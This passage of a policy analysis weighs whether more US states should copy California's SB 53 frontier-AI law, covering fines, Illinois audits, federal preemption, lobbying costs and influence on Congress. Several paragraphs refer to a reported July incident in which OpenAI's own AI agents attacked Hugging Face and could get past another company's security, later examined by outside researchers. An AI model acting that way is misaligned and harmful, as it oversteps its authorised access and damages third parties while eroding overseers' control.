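More enforcement is useful only if it changes what companies do, and the fines are too small to change much. A first violation of all three laws would carry maximum penalties totaling $3 million. If each state had a 30% chance of winning the maximum, the expected cost would be $900,000, compared with $300,000 under California's law alone. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, $900,000 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and court orders probably deter companies more, but a second lawsuit over the same breach adds less to either than the first.

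### Stricter clauses

A stricter clause in one state's law can affect a company's practices everywhere. Crowell & Moring recommends that developers plan for the shortest reporting deadlines and start looking for auditors, because Illinois will require both. Illinois's audit requirement therefore probably adds more than having another state as an enforcer.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a legal right to information could add. OpenAI let the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

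If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor tests and investigate anything unusual, an auditor with the access Illinois guarantees could have asked what happened in May, but not whether the promise was strong enough.

Once Illinois audits begin in 2028, the same requirement in a fourth state would mostly serve as a backup. A clause that no state has yet would add more. The obvious choice after July is a broader definition of a reportable incident. The monitoring rule OpenAI wants California to adopt would target conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Without waiting for California, another state could go slightly further and require developers to report such conduct.

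### Insurance and practice

Further state laws also protect against the loss of California's. A future legislature could weaken SB 53, or a court could strike down part of it, but a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California would not bind the courts that cover New York and Illinois. Engine notes that a federal court has already declined to block a different California law on disclosing AI training data, so the immediate risk seems modest. A federal ceiling or a Supreme Court ruling could still remove all the state laws at once.

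A better argument for a further state law is that it would give regulators practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report also says the state should make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome, including Michael Chen at California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic.

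A second state learns little by receiving the same documents as the first, and more by trying something different, such as New York's rule-making office or Illinois's audits. The 2027 legislative sessions will be the first in which sponsors can draft bills with the Hugging Face attack in mind, since Illinois legislators passed SB 315 six weeks too early to do so.

### Influence on Congress

State laws may matter most as models for a federal law. CSIS argues that letting states experiment could speed up national legislation, and much of the FRONTIER Act's text is already copied from state laws.

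Illinois probably helped settle how a federal audit would work, but not whether Congress would consider one. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act already required outside audits, and its sponsors released it only eight days after the Illinois House approved SB 315. They are unlikely to have added the requirement in that time, although they could have followed the Illinois negotiations earlier. The wording of the later FRONTIER Act is better evidence of borrowing from Illinois.

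The White House seems to have responded more to new AI capabilities than to state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the administration then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made participation voluntary. Another state law would probably have had less effect than Mythos on an administration that was trying to remove such laws.

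### The costs

For the companies with the heaviest duties, a matching law adds little beyond extra filings and a share of the state's expenses. Engine objects to state AI laws in general because a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of rules. This is a good argument against many of the 1,500 or more AI bills that legislators introduced in 2026, but a weak one against copies of SB 53, because an identical frontier law hardly adds to the inconsistency.

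This argument is stronger against stricter clauses. Schweikert reported that Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups and small AI companies, said the Illinois audits broke with the principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. The clauses most likely to improve safety therefore also add most to compliance costs, though for now large companies would bear nearly all of those costs.

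More companies may have to comply in future. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Companies below the revenue threshold would have only the lighter duties.

Copying SB 53 could also make a weak standard permanent. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the Illinois law a positive development but a low baseline. He told Schweikert that the real question was whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or let modest ones "get locked in as the long-term norm".

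There is evidence that copying holds standards in place, and also that standards can still rise. New York weakened its law to match California's, and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts evaluations partly because they differed from what Illinois had done. Each additional state that copies existing law makes that objection more persuasive. But Illinois added audits, and OpenAI asked California for stricter rules within eight months of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI did so only after its own agents had attacked another company, so legislators shouldn't count on standards rising without a crisis.

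Another risk is that more state laws will provoke federal preemption. One more frontier law probably adds little to this risk, because the campaign for preemption began before any state had enacted a frontier law and targets state AI laws in general. The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, and Engine notes that supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

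The invented numbers above can illustrate how much further state laws would have to raise the chance of a ceiling to cancel the gain in enforcement. Suppose the chance of a ceiling was 30% with only California's law in place, and that a ceiling would leave nobody to enforce the rules. The overall chance of action on a breach would then be 21%. With three independent state enforcers, the chance of a ceiling would have to rise to about 68% to bring the chance of action back down to 21%. If the enforcers' decisions were highly correlated, a much smaller rise would cancel the gain.

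Lobbying for another state law also takes money and staff time that advocates could use elsewhere. If every attempt cost the nearly $50,000 that Encode and the Secure AI Project spent on lobbying in Nebraska, one success in 11 proposals would mean about $550,000 in lobbying fees per law. Uncertainty in the success rate alone widens that estimate to between about $120,000 and more than $20 million. The same staff could instead have worked on SB 53's definition of an incident or on the federal bill.

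### What would have happened without advocates

Groups that promote state laws can claim credit only for benefits that would not have occurred without them. In Illinois, this share is probably small for the law as a whole and larger for its audits. If Illinois had a 60% chance of passing a law without organised advocacy, advocates could claim 40% of the 14.7 points that a third enforcer adds in the example, or about 6 points. The 40% chance of a ceiling reduces this to about 3.5 points.

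The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Encode and the Secure AI Project were not tied to particular bills, so they are little help in judging the value of a single law. A former OpenAI employee gave Mission Local a rough estimate that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That is plausible for audits, since 21 months passed between Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the signing of the Illinois law. But the estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have survived challenges in court and in Congress. It also can't be applied to another copy of SB 53, because SB 1047 was the first and strictest of these bills.

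Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a more limited claim, that by then the state could have started working out mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Both men worked to pass the bill, and neither can show that it would have prevented the attack. Still, their argument is a reason to put effort into stricter duties rather than into spreading the existing ones to more states.

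Congress would probably have taken up frontier AI in 2026 even without the state laws, because of Mythos and the July attack. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, responded to the attack by repeating his call for a federal regulator. But the bill's drafters would have had no enacted American law to copy. The closest text might have been Anthropic's 2025 proposal, which did not include audits or incident reports.
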